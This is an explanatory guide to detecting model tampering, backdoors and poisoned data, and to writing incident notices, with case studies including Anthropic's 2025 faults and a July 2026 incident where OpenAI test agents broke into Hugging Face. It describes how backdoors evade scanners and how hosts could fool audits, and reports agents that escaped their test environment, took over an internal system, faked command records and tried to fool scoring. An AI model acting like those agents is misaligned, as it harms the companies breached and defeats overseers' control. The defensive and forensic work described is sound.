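The provider starts by computing the cryptographic hash of every weight file and comparing it with the hash recorded at release. It should do this on each server that runs the model, because an intruder may have changed one server's copy and left central storage alone. The recorded hashes also have to be kept somewhere the intruder couldn't reach, since someone who can replace a weight file can usually replace a list of hashes stored beside it.

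A digital signature makes the list much harder to forge. The provider signs the list with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format in which one signature covers a whole set of files. The set can include the weights, configuration files, data sets and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Covering all these files is useful because an attacker can change a model's behaviour without touching the weights, as with the poisoned chat templates on Hugging Face.

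Some mismatches are not caused by tampering, because providers often compress a model to run on a different chip. The provider therefore needs a signed record for every version it deploys.

Checking the weights against the provider's signature won't reveal a backdoor that was there before the provider signed them. Google (2025) describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights". A programmer can spot a suspicious line by reading ordinary software, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading billions of numbers.

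Hashes can protect training data in the same way. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a coalition that sets standards for recording where digital files came from, explains how a developer can use a data set's recorded hash to check that nobody has poisoned it. This detects changes made after the provider collected the data, but not changes made earlier to a web page it came from.

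A hash also covers only the file on disk. Someone who controls a server can change the weights in memory after the server loads them, or alter answers before they are sent. Sharif proposes signed records for the training data, the weights, each running copy of the model and each answer, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft is an individual's proposal, not a standard, but it gives a fair list of what a provider leaves unproven when it checks only the weights. Even with signed answers, an intruder who controlled a server could probably use its key to sign altered ones.

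Next, the provider checks the system prompt, the filters, the serving software and the rules that route requests to particular servers. It should read these from the running machines and compare them with the last approved versions. This comparison would have revealed the edits to Grok's prompt, which a hash of the weights would not have shown.

An edit made with a stolen login can look like any other approved change. To catch one, an investigator can ask each engineer named in the change history for the period of the intrusion whether they made the changes listed under their name. This check misses settings that have no history, such as a switch on an administrator's page that doesn't log who flipped it.

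To test behaviour, the provider sends the same prompts to the live service and to a saved earlier version on separate machines, then compares the responses. The saved version has to be older than the intrusion, because a later copy may contain the same alteration. Because the prompts go through the live service, this test can reveal changes to weights in memory or to the serving software. It misses changes that are too small to detect with the number of prompts used, and behaviour that none of the prompts provokes.

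### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the saved version gives harmful answers to 2% of a set of risky test prompts, and the provider wants to know whether the rate has risen to 3%. The number of prompts it must send to each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that one comparison in 20 between identical versions will raise a false alarm. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will catch a real rise of this size four times out of five. With rates of 0.02 and 0.03, n is 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 prompts per version.

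The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the size of the rise. The provider needs about 1,100 prompts per version to detect a doubling from 2% to 4%, but about 315,000 to detect a rise from 2% to 2.1%. Grading two sets of 3,800 answers at 30 seconds each would take one person 63 hours, so most providers would have another model do it. If that model misses half of the harmful answers, a rise from 2% to 3% will appear as a rise from 1% to 1.5%, and the provider will need about 7,700 prompts per version instead of 3,800.

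An average can also hide a severe change on one topic. A rise in the overall rate of harmful answers from 2% to 3% could mean that the rate is now 52% on a topic that makes up a fiftieth of the test. It therefore makes sense to report results by topic as well, and to include more prompts on subjects an attacker would care about.

For some kinds of tampering, an unaltered model would be expected to give no bad answers. A provider might search 10,000 answers to random prompts for links to a malicious website and find none. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The provider can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%. At five million requests a day, that still allows up to about 1,500 bad answers a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the provider would need about 15 million answers with no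 such links, or three days' traffic.

This limit applies only to requests like those in the sample, so it does not cover a backdoor whose trigger was never tried. If the trigger is a company name that appears in one request in a million, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. The model could pass the test perfectly and still give that company a sabotaged answer every time. If the trigger is a secret phrase, ordinary traffic may never include it, but the attacker can send it at any time.

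*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which models behaved helpfully during evaluation but became harmful when the context changed, such as when a particular year appeared in the system prompt. Such models pass standard safety evaluations. A provider is slightly more likely to detect the harmful behaviour if it varies the dates, customer names and system prompts in its tests, but it can't try every possible phrase.

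### What customers can test from outside

Customers who reach a model over the internet can test whether its answers have changed, even though they can't hash its files. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the basic method, which compares a sample of answers from the service under test with a sample from a reference. The reference can be a trusted copy of the published weights or the same service at an earlier date.

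In their simulations, the researchers asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, collecting about ten answers per snippet, each up to 50 tokens long. The test counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the two models probably differ. The customer can check whether chance could explain the gap by shuffling the answers between the two samples many times and recomputing the gap each time.

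With this little data, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the output). It could also detect further training. When the researchers trained a model on computer code, the change showed up in its continuations of Wikipedia text. A customer may therefore detect an alteration without guessing its subject. In the summer of 2024, the researchers audited 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, each endpoint being a particular model at a particular provider. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published.

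At a dollar each, audits become expensive when run hourly on many services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method that uses the probabilities some services return with each token. The method sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and checks whether the average probabilities have shifted. The probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, partly because a server processes each request alongside other people's, so the method compares averages instead of looking for an exact match.

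Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called B3IT that needs only the model's answers. It uses temperature zero, where a model picks its most likely next token. For most prompts, the first token is then always the same, even after a slight change to the model. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model switches between them from one request to the next. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie. The customer finds five such prompts, records 50 answers to each, and later sends each prompt three more times to see whether both tokens still appear.

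The table compares how well the methods detect small, deliberate changes to open models. Accuracy is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The B3IT figures come from a larger set of models, so small differences between them and the other figures mean little.

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
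|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers of up to 50 tokens | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | First token, on prompts with a near-tie | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The newer methods can detect a single step of further training. But all the methods tested in 2025 had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. An attacker who altered a model this way, or who altered a customer's add-on, might go undetected.

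Changes of some kind are common. The 2025 study tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in openly published models. When the researchers asked some of the providers what had happened, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. In the 2026 study, 8 of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, which had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different model twice the size.

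None of these changes is known to be tampering, and the tests can't show whether any of them is. A new graphics chip, a cheaper compressed model and a planted backdoor can all produce the same alert. A customer who gets an alert should therefore tell the provider when it occurred and ask which entry in the provider's change history explains it. If no entry does, the provider has good reason to investigate. The replies from Lambda and Nebius suggest that customers will need a contract that requires the provider to answer.

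These methods can also help with backdoors in a way that ordinary safety tests can't, because a customer could notice a change in the model without finding the trigger. Planting a backdoor usually means training the model further, which tends to shift its answers slightly even on prompts without the trigger. Chauvin and colleagues list backdoors among the changes they want to catch, but they tested their method on ordinary training, random noise and the removal of weights, so it may not work as well on a backdoor designed to be subtle. The method also needs a baseline from before the change, so a customer who starts collecting answers after hearing about a break-in has nothing to compare them with.

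When a customer tests whether a host is serving the right model, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found that some weren't serving the model they advertised. It warns that a pass doesn't prove the service is always faithful, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A dishonest host, or an intruder who controls one, could also recognise the test prompts and answer them from an unaltered copy of the model. A test that sends the single letter "x" every hour is easy to spot, so a customer worried about deliberate deception should vary its prompts and mix them with normal traffic.

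### Backdoors and poisoned data

Poisoned data can be a tiny fraction of a model's training data. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean training data. A provider investigating a possible poisoning may therefore be searching for a few hundred documents among billions.

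Providers screen training data for harmful content, but passing the screen is weak evidence that the data is safe. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that a Claude model could write training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses and still made a small research model misaligned. The test deliberately favoured the attacker by letting Claude practise against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. The researchers never deployed the resulting models. A real attacker would probably get fewer attempts, but a provider still shouldn't tell customers that its data was safe solely because it passed screening.

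Investigators could instead train a test model on a suspicious batch of data and see whether it misbehaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this can also fail, because poisoned data that does almost nothing on its own can create a backdoor once it is mixed with clean data. In one harmless demonstration, the planted behaviour was answering in German. A model trained only on the poisoned examples never answered in German, but a model trained on the same examples plus a much larger amount of clean data did so 72% of the time when the trigger was present, and never without it.

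The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. With the trigger, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when trained on poisoned data alone and 15.7% when trained on the mixture. With an ordinary prompt, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, about the same as the untrained model, so a standard safety test would have missed the increase.

Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models and a simple image classifier, and built the poisoned data themselves. They haven't tested the effect in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, or in full retraining of larger models. Even so, it would be unwise to clear a suspicious batch by testing it on its own. A better test is to train one model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without the batch, then compare them. This is affordable for a small customised model but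 very expensive for a frontier model. Investigators may also still miss a backdoor if they never try its trigger.

Other researchers try to trace a model's behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attack on Language Models with Influence Function* (Li, 2025) uses a statistical tool that estimates how much each example affected the model's answers. Investigators can use this approach without knowing the attack in advance, which helps because poisoned examples often look just like clean ones. The calculations have traditionally required too much computing power for large models and data sets.

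Investigators can also examine the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports on Trigger in the Haystack, a Microsoft scanner designed to reconstruct hidden triggers. The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well on backdoors that made a model write insecure code, which can take many forms, and reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models tested.

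These are good results, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The 5 misses out of 41 matter more to a provider that hopes to rule out a backdoor. If investigators put the chance of a backdoor at 10% before scanning, a clean result should lower it to about 1.3%. That estimate assumes their model resembles the ones in the study, which had at most 14 billion parameters, so the scanner can't certify a large frontier model.

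A scan can also give investigators a lead when it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts close to a trigger. One of the test models had a backdoor that responded to a special marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. Investigators could then try variations on those phrases by hand. But a provider that required bad behaviour as proof of a backdoor might dismiss such a result.

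Such tools can miss some triggers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model in which the developers had planted a harmless trigger, a short Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. The trigger's signal passes through the model separately from its normal processing of language, so a defence that looks inside the model for signs of French would miss it. The researchers already knew about the trigger, whereas a provider usually won't know whether there is one.

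A backdoor may be easier to catch when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites controlled experiments in which simple classifiers, using a model's internal activity, separated normal behaviour from imminent misbehaviour with an accuracy score above 0.99. Some did so without any information about the trigger. A provider that can't rule out a backdoor could run such a classifier on live traffic while it investigates. But these backdoors were artificially planted, and the results may not carry over to a real attack. Returning to a version from before the suspected poisoning is safer, if one exists.

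### Counting the altered answers

Once a provider has confirmed an alteration, it needs to work out when the altered version was in use and how many requests it answered. If a service handles 200,000 requests an hour and an altered version serves 6% of them for nine hours, that version answers 200,000 × 9 × 0.06 = 108,000 requests.

The 6% has to be the average share, not the peak. An altered version that served 2% of traffic for six hours and 14% for the next three would average 6%. A provider that used the peak share for all nine hours would count 252,000 requests, more than twice the true number. If the share varied, the provider should multiply each hour's share by that hour's traffic and add the results.

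If 6% of requests received altered answers, the number of customers affected depends on how the service assigns requests to servers. If it sends each request to a server at random, a customer who made 50 requests during the window has about a 95% chance of having received at least one altered answer, so nearly every regular customer needs a notice. If it keeps each customer on one server, about 94% of customers received no altered answers and the rest received only altered ones. The provider can then write to that small group and tell them to recheck everything.

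The window starts when the altered version first answers a customer, which may be weeks after the break-in. The provider often knows only that a file was intact at one check and altered at the next. Until it has better evidence, it should count from the last check the file passed. With daily checks, this could add as much as 24 hours to the window, or 288,000 requests at the rate in the example. With hourly checks, it would add at most one hour, or 12,000 requests.

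The period in which customers may receive altered output lasts at least until the last altered copy of the model is taken out of service. This may be hours after an engineer orders the rollback, because servers take time to restart. Some services also store answers to common questions and reuse them, so the provider has to clear those answers or customers will keep receiving altered output after the model is restored.

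If the provider's logs label each request with the exact version of the weights, system prompt and filters that handled it, the provider can list the affected requests by customer instead of estimating them. It doesn't need to keep the text of conversations to do this, so even a customer with strict privacy terms can get an exact list of times and request numbers. If an intruder could have changed the weights without changing the version label, the provider has to sort requests by server and time instead.

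A first count can also be too low because the provider searched in too few places. Anthropic's hurried scan of about 141,000 test transcripts in July 2026 missed an incident, and the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. A provider looking for altered answers could search its logs in the same two stages, although nobody had altered the models in these cases.

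The wider search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The designers of the wider search also knew what the four incidents looked like, which may have made them easier to find than an unknown one.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, gives an unusually detailed count of answers degraded by faults that overlapped in August and early September. The faults were accidental, but Anthropic had to establish which versions, dates and customers were affected, as a company would after tampering.

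| Fault | Models | When it began | When Anthropic fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September, platform by platform |
| Stray characters and obvious errors appeared in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Effects ended on 28 August for Opus and 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| A software bug sometimes discarded the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

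Anthropic gave the most detail about the misrouted requests. At first they made up 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how the service spread its traffic raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This was higher than even the peak share of requests because many people send requests over several weeks. Some users fared much worse than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that someone whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have later ones go there too.

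The breakdown by platform helped customers decide what to recheck. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The stray characters didn't affect either platform. A company that used Claude only through Google could reasonably decide to recheck nothing.

The account also gives no total number of affected requests for any of the faults, and no percentages for the stray characters or the discarded tokens. Readers can't work out a total for the misrouted requests either, because Anthropic published the share misrouted at the start and in the worst hour, but not the average. The account doesn't offer customers a way to find out which of their requests were affected. It dates the code change behind the discarded tokens to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another, so a cautious customer would start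 from the earlier date.

Anthropic could not reproduce the token bug on Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change there anyway and told readers that some requests might have been affected. A provider dealing with tampering could be similarly open about what it can't establish by listing the models it has confirmed as altered separately from those it only suspects.

The account also shows how the checks can fail. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change it had made that day, which its engineers had considered routine.

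An investigator who suspects tampering could avoid that mistake by putting customers' complaints and every recent change, however routine, on a single timeline before running any tests. Deliberate tampering may be harder to notice than these faults were, because an attacker would try to avoid anything as obvious as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer.

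## Writing the first notice, the updates and the final report

A provider usually has to send its first notice before it has finished investigating, so the notice will have gaps and may contain mistakes. Recipients can cope with these if the provider separates what it knows from what it is still checking and tells them when it will write again. The provider then fills the gaps in dated updates and sets out the whole case in a final report.

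### What belongs in each stage

| | First notice | Update | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | What happened, which version, start and end times or best estimates, whether the intruder still has access | New facts, and corrections to old ones | The full sequence of events and its cause |
| Unknowns | Each open question, and whether anyone can still answer it | Questions answered since the last notice, and new ones | What nobody will be able to establish, and why |
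| Evidence examined | Records searched so far, the dates they cover, known gaps | Records searched since the last notice | Every source, its gaps, and the terms of any outside review |
| Steps for the recipient | What to do now, such as replacing a key | New, changed or withdrawn advice | What is still worth doing, and which precautions can end |
| Next update | A date and time | A date and time | A contact for anyone with new evidence |

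A fact belongs in the first notice only if the provider can name the record that supports it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) sorts statements about an incident into four groups: confirmed, assessed, unknown and corrected. A confirmed statement has named evidence to support it, while an assessed one is an interpretation of the evidence. Early statements about who was behind an intrusion, or why they did it, are nearly always assessments. A provider that presents them as facts will probably have to correct them.

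Writing the unknowns as specific questions helps customers plan. A customer with its own version of a model can plan around "We do not yet know whether the intruder opened customers' modified models", but not around "Our investigation is continuing".

The provider should choose a date for the next update that it can keep even if it learns nothing new. A gap of two or three days is reasonable at first, and a week or more once the facts are established. A one-line update saying that nothing has changed is still useful, because customers will otherwise wonder whether the investigation has ended.

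### Three levels of assurance

"No evidence of tampering" means only that the provider found nothing where it looked, and a provider that had barely looked could truthfully write it. Customers often take it to mean that the model is intact.

| Wording | What the reader may conclude | What the provider must have done first |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no evidence of tampering" | A search that could have found tampering found none | Searched records that would show tampering, and named the records and dates |
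| "We checked it and found it unaltered" | The thing checked matches a trusted original | Compared every copy in question with a reference the intruder couldn't reach |
| "We cannot exclude tampering" | Nobody can settle the question with the present evidence | Identified the gap, and looked for other records that might fill it |

The value of a "no evidence" finding depends on how good the search was. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 20% chance that someone altered a model. If their search would catch nine alterations out of ten, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. If it would catch only three out of ten, the chance falls only to 0.14 / 0.94, or about 15%. The provider could report "no evidence" in both cases, so it also has to describe the search.

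"Checked and found unaltered" is a much stronger claim, but it applies only to the moment of the check. An intruder could replace a file on Saturday and restore the original on Sunday, and a hash taken on Monday would match. To reassure customers about the weekend, the provider also needs a record of changes to the file. The provider should also name the parts it compared, because a match for the weights doesn't cover the system prompt.

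A provider can overuse the phrase "cannot exclude". Lawyers like it because nobody can exclude everything, so it is never wrong. It is useful only if the provider also gives a reason, such as "because we kept no logs before 1 December", and says whether further investigation could change the answer.

### Hugging Face's notice and reconstruction

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies published a first notice, updates and a long final account, so readers can compare what the two companies knew and wrote at each stage.

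Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, three days after it had cut off the intruder. It wrote that someone had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It didn't yet know whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data, or which AI model was behind it. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This was a good first notice, but it lacked exact dates. Hugging Face wrote only that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and that the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend. It also gave no date for the next update, and one reader asked in the comments how to receive future notices.

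Hugging Face gave two levels of assurance in one sentence. It had found "no evidence of tampering" with the models, datasets and apps that users publish on its site, while its own software packages had been "verified clean". It did not explain how it had checked either group, but the difference in wording makes sense. The company can compare its own packages with its build records, but it has no trusted originals for millions of files that their owners may change at any time. Someone who had downloaded a model that weekend should therefore have taken the sentence to mean that a search had found no tampering, not that their particular file had been verified. Hugging Face could have suggested comparing the file's hash with that of an earlier copy or one from the model's developer.

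The reconstruction of 27 July supplied most of what the first notice lacked. Its summary, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, gives a time range to the minute, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face based the timeline on about 17,600 actions, which it had recovered from the agents' logs on an outside machine and matched with its platform's records. It also properly limited the claim to the actions it had been "able to recover".

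Hugging Face was less careful about the effect on customers. It wrote that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and some records of searches, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, apps or packages "were affected". After eleven days of forensic work, it had reason to be more confident than on 16 July, but investigators had recovered only part of the log, so it couldn't be sure that nothing else was affected. The evidence supported a narrower statement, such as "We found no effect on any others in the records we recovered".

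Dubach points out that the figure of five covers only customer content. The agents also reached an internal database, production credentials and some source code, and one object they opened contained 136 keys. They gained permission to make changes, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped. Dubach recommends describing access, modification and publication in separate sentences. A provider whose weight storage was breached could likewise state separately that the intruder read the files, that the intruder had permission to change them, and that the files still matched the signed originals.

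### Hugging Face's corrections

Hugging Face corrected the reconstruction several times within days. According to Dubach, one edit clarified that the campaign had lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. Customers need the shorter period to decide which days to recheck, and investigators need the longer one to decide which logs to keep. Another edit weakened the claim that the five datasets contained test answers, saying instead that their names and files "suggest a connection" to the test.

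The correction that mattered most to an outside company concerned Modal, which runs other companies' code on its servers. The reconstruction named Modal as infrastructure that the agents had used as a base, and news stories then reported that the agents had got into Modal's systems. Modal replied in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* that its platform was "not compromised in any way" and that the agents had run code only inside one customer's application, which that customer had left open to the internet. Hugging Face changed its text to match Modal's account.

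*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) called this a quiet update. Anyone can find the edit in the page's public change history, but few of the people who read the first version would know to look. A dated correction at the top of the page would have reached more of them. A provider that plans to name another company should also show that company the passage before publication, since it may spot a mistake in minutes.

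### OpenAI's notice and updates

OpenAI (2026) published its first notice on 21 July. It accepted responsibility clearly, named one of the models, and explained that it had switched off some safeguards for the test. But it gave no dates for the intrusion, for its own discovery or for when it told Hugging Face. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", which was accurate but easy to misread. The final report shows that the alert came six days after Hugging Face ended the intrusion.

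OpenAI also promised more details without saying when. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that it repeated the promise three days later, again without a timeline. An update on 28 July disclosed that the models had used four accounts on four other services, whose owners OpenAI would notify directly. OpenAI wrote that "based on our review to date" it had found nothing else as serious. The phrase limits the claim in time, but readers also needed to know which records OpenAI had reviewed. An update on 29 July named the outside firms helping OpenAI.

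The final report came on 26 August, 36 days after the first notice. In it, OpenAI gave the dates that were missing in July.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| The models enter Hugging Face's production systems (11 July) until Hugging Face cuts them off (13 July) | About 2½ days |
| Hugging Face cuts them off until it tells the public (16 July) | 3 days |
| The models enter Hugging Face's systems until OpenAI's alert (19 July) | 8 days |
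| OpenAI's alert until it tells Hugging Face (20 July) | 1 day |
| OpenAI tells Hugging Face until it tells the public (21 July) | 1 day |

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew, and nearly all of the delay came before the alert. Hugging Face could not have told OpenAI sooner, because it did not know whose models they were. Its public notice prompted OpenAI to get in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its models had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. The published accounts don't include the date they found it. If they had it by 17 July, the two companies could have made the connection three days earlier by comparing technical details in that first conversation.

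OpenAI also disclosed two alerts from before the intrusion, though few companies volunteer such facts. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from the same kind of test, and staff let the test continue. After another alert on 5 July they found that models had taken control of an internal system and shut it down, but testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

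The report still contains a reassurance with no stated limits. In the introduction, OpenAI states that the activity had "no impact" on its customers' data or its products, but does not say there which records it checked. Elsewhere it was more careful, confirming that an agent had replaced a trusted file in an internal store and writing that it had found no evidence that any other test had run the substitute.

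### The outside review

On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the models' work. Their scope excluded the extent of the compromise, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, so their review can't confirm how far the models got. A reader who sees "independently reviewed" should check which questions the reviewers answered.

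Wijk and colleagues described their evidence far more fully than most incident reports do. To check whether OpenAI had given them most of the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also found that agents had faked the record of some commands in about 7% of transcripts. The fakes they found were small and obvious. They said they could not rule out subtler ones because a good fake would be hard to detect, and giving that reason lets readers weigh the caveat.

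The reviewers also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, to analyse most of the data, and warned that it might have misled them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text except the scope and terms of the work. The reviewers stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had marked a removal. OpenAI's right to redact limits their independence, but readers at least know about it.

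The review also contradicted what both companies published in July about the models' motive. OpenAI wrote in its first notice that "all evidence suggests" the models were fixed on finding a solution to the test. Hugging Face wrote in its reconstruction six days later that it believed they wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's final report, published the same day as the review, still describes an attempt to steal solutions. Customers didn't need to know the motive in July, and both companies could have left it out until they had read the transcripts.

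### What was still missing

Arnold and Llerena listed the questions that OpenAI's first notice left unanswered, some of them taken from Stephen Casper. They did not blame OpenAI, which had published its summary voluntarily. Readers can also use their list, shortened here, to check the later accounts.

| Question | Answered on 21 July? | Answered by 26 August? |
|---|---|---|
| How well had OpenAI secured the test environment? | Only in general terms | Yes |
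| What prompts and incentives did the models have? | Only the general aim | In outline, without the exact prompt |
| How did the models differ from public ones? | Partly | Mostly |
| How and when did OpenAI detect the breach? | No date | Yes |
| How much time and effort did it take to stop? | No | Yes |
| Had OpenAI seen similar incidents before? | No | Yes, going back to May |
| How quickly did it tell those affected? | No | Yes, for Hugging Face |
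| When will testing resume, and with what safeguards? | Stronger protections, no date | Case by case, under new restrictions |
| Is any harm continuing? | Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its side | Yes: models were active in OpenAI's own systems until about 20 July |
| What remains uncertain? | No | Partly, mostly by the outside reviewers |

OpenAI could have answered several of these questions on 21 July. It knew when its alert had come and when it had called Hugging Face, and could have given both dates in one sentence. Other answers needed weeks of work. OpenAI could not reasonably have been expected to give a full history of earlier incidents within two days of the alert, but it could have listed this as an open question.

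In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) says the most notable omission from the final report is the prompt. She also found the report much less technical than Hugging Face's, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena to compel further details.

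The questions about detection, delay, earlier signs, continuing harm and remaining uncertainty apply unchanged to a stolen model. Instead of asking about prompts, a regulator would want to know how much of the model the thief copied and whether the copy will run.

### An invented theft on 1 March 2027

Suppose that a developer called Larkfield discovers at 09:00 UTC on Monday 1 March 2027 that someone has probably copied the weights of its model Larkfield 4. The company knows of no harm. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice, trains models large enough for the American state laws to apply, and has no listed shares. In a more serious version of the scenario, police tell Larkfield at 15:00 on Tuesday that criminals used a copy of the model in an attack on a hospital that injured a patient.

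| Recipient | Due with no known harm | Due if police report the injury on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Saturday 6 March | Still 6 March, or Thursday 4 March if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure |
| New York and Illinois | Nothing | Friday 5 March, 15:00 |
| California | Nothing | Wednesday 17 March |
| Police or another suitable authority, under the state laws | Nothing, though Larkfield should call anyway | Wednesday 3 March, 15:00, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
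| EU data protection authority | Nothing, unless the theft exposed personal data; then Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | The same |
| Customers | Whatever their contracts promise | The same, plus a prompt correction of any notice that reported no harm |

The injury also makes it easier to count the theft as a serious incident under the EU AI Act's own definition, so a developer that hadn't signed the Code would have much less reason to hold back its report.

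Larkfield doesn't need to wait for Saturday. It could send this to the AI Office on Monday evening:

> This first report gives the facts as of 18:00 UTC on Monday 1 March 2027. Someone outside the company has probably copied all the weights of Larkfield 4, version 4.2. We discovered this at 09:00 today. Between 22:10 on 26 February and 03:50 on 27 February (UTC), an administrator's account read all 412 weight files from an address we do not recognise. Our key service unlocked the files, and our network sent about 1 TB, the size of the model, to one outside server. We know of no harm to anyone. We have searched the storage, key and traffic logs from 1 December 2026 to today. We kept no earlier logs, so we cannot exclude earlier access. All the files in storage and the copies on 36 of our 60 servers match the signed hashes from release. We have not yet checked the other 24 servers. We found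 no evidence that the account opened customers' modified models. We do not yet know how the intruder got the password, who holds the copy, or whether the intruder used other accounts. We closed the account and its sessions at 10:20 today, began replacing our keys, and stopped deleting logs automatically. We suggest warning cloud companies to look for new accounts running a model of this size. We can send the outside server's address by a secure channel. We will send an update by 12:00 UTC on Thursday 4 March, even if we have nothing new.

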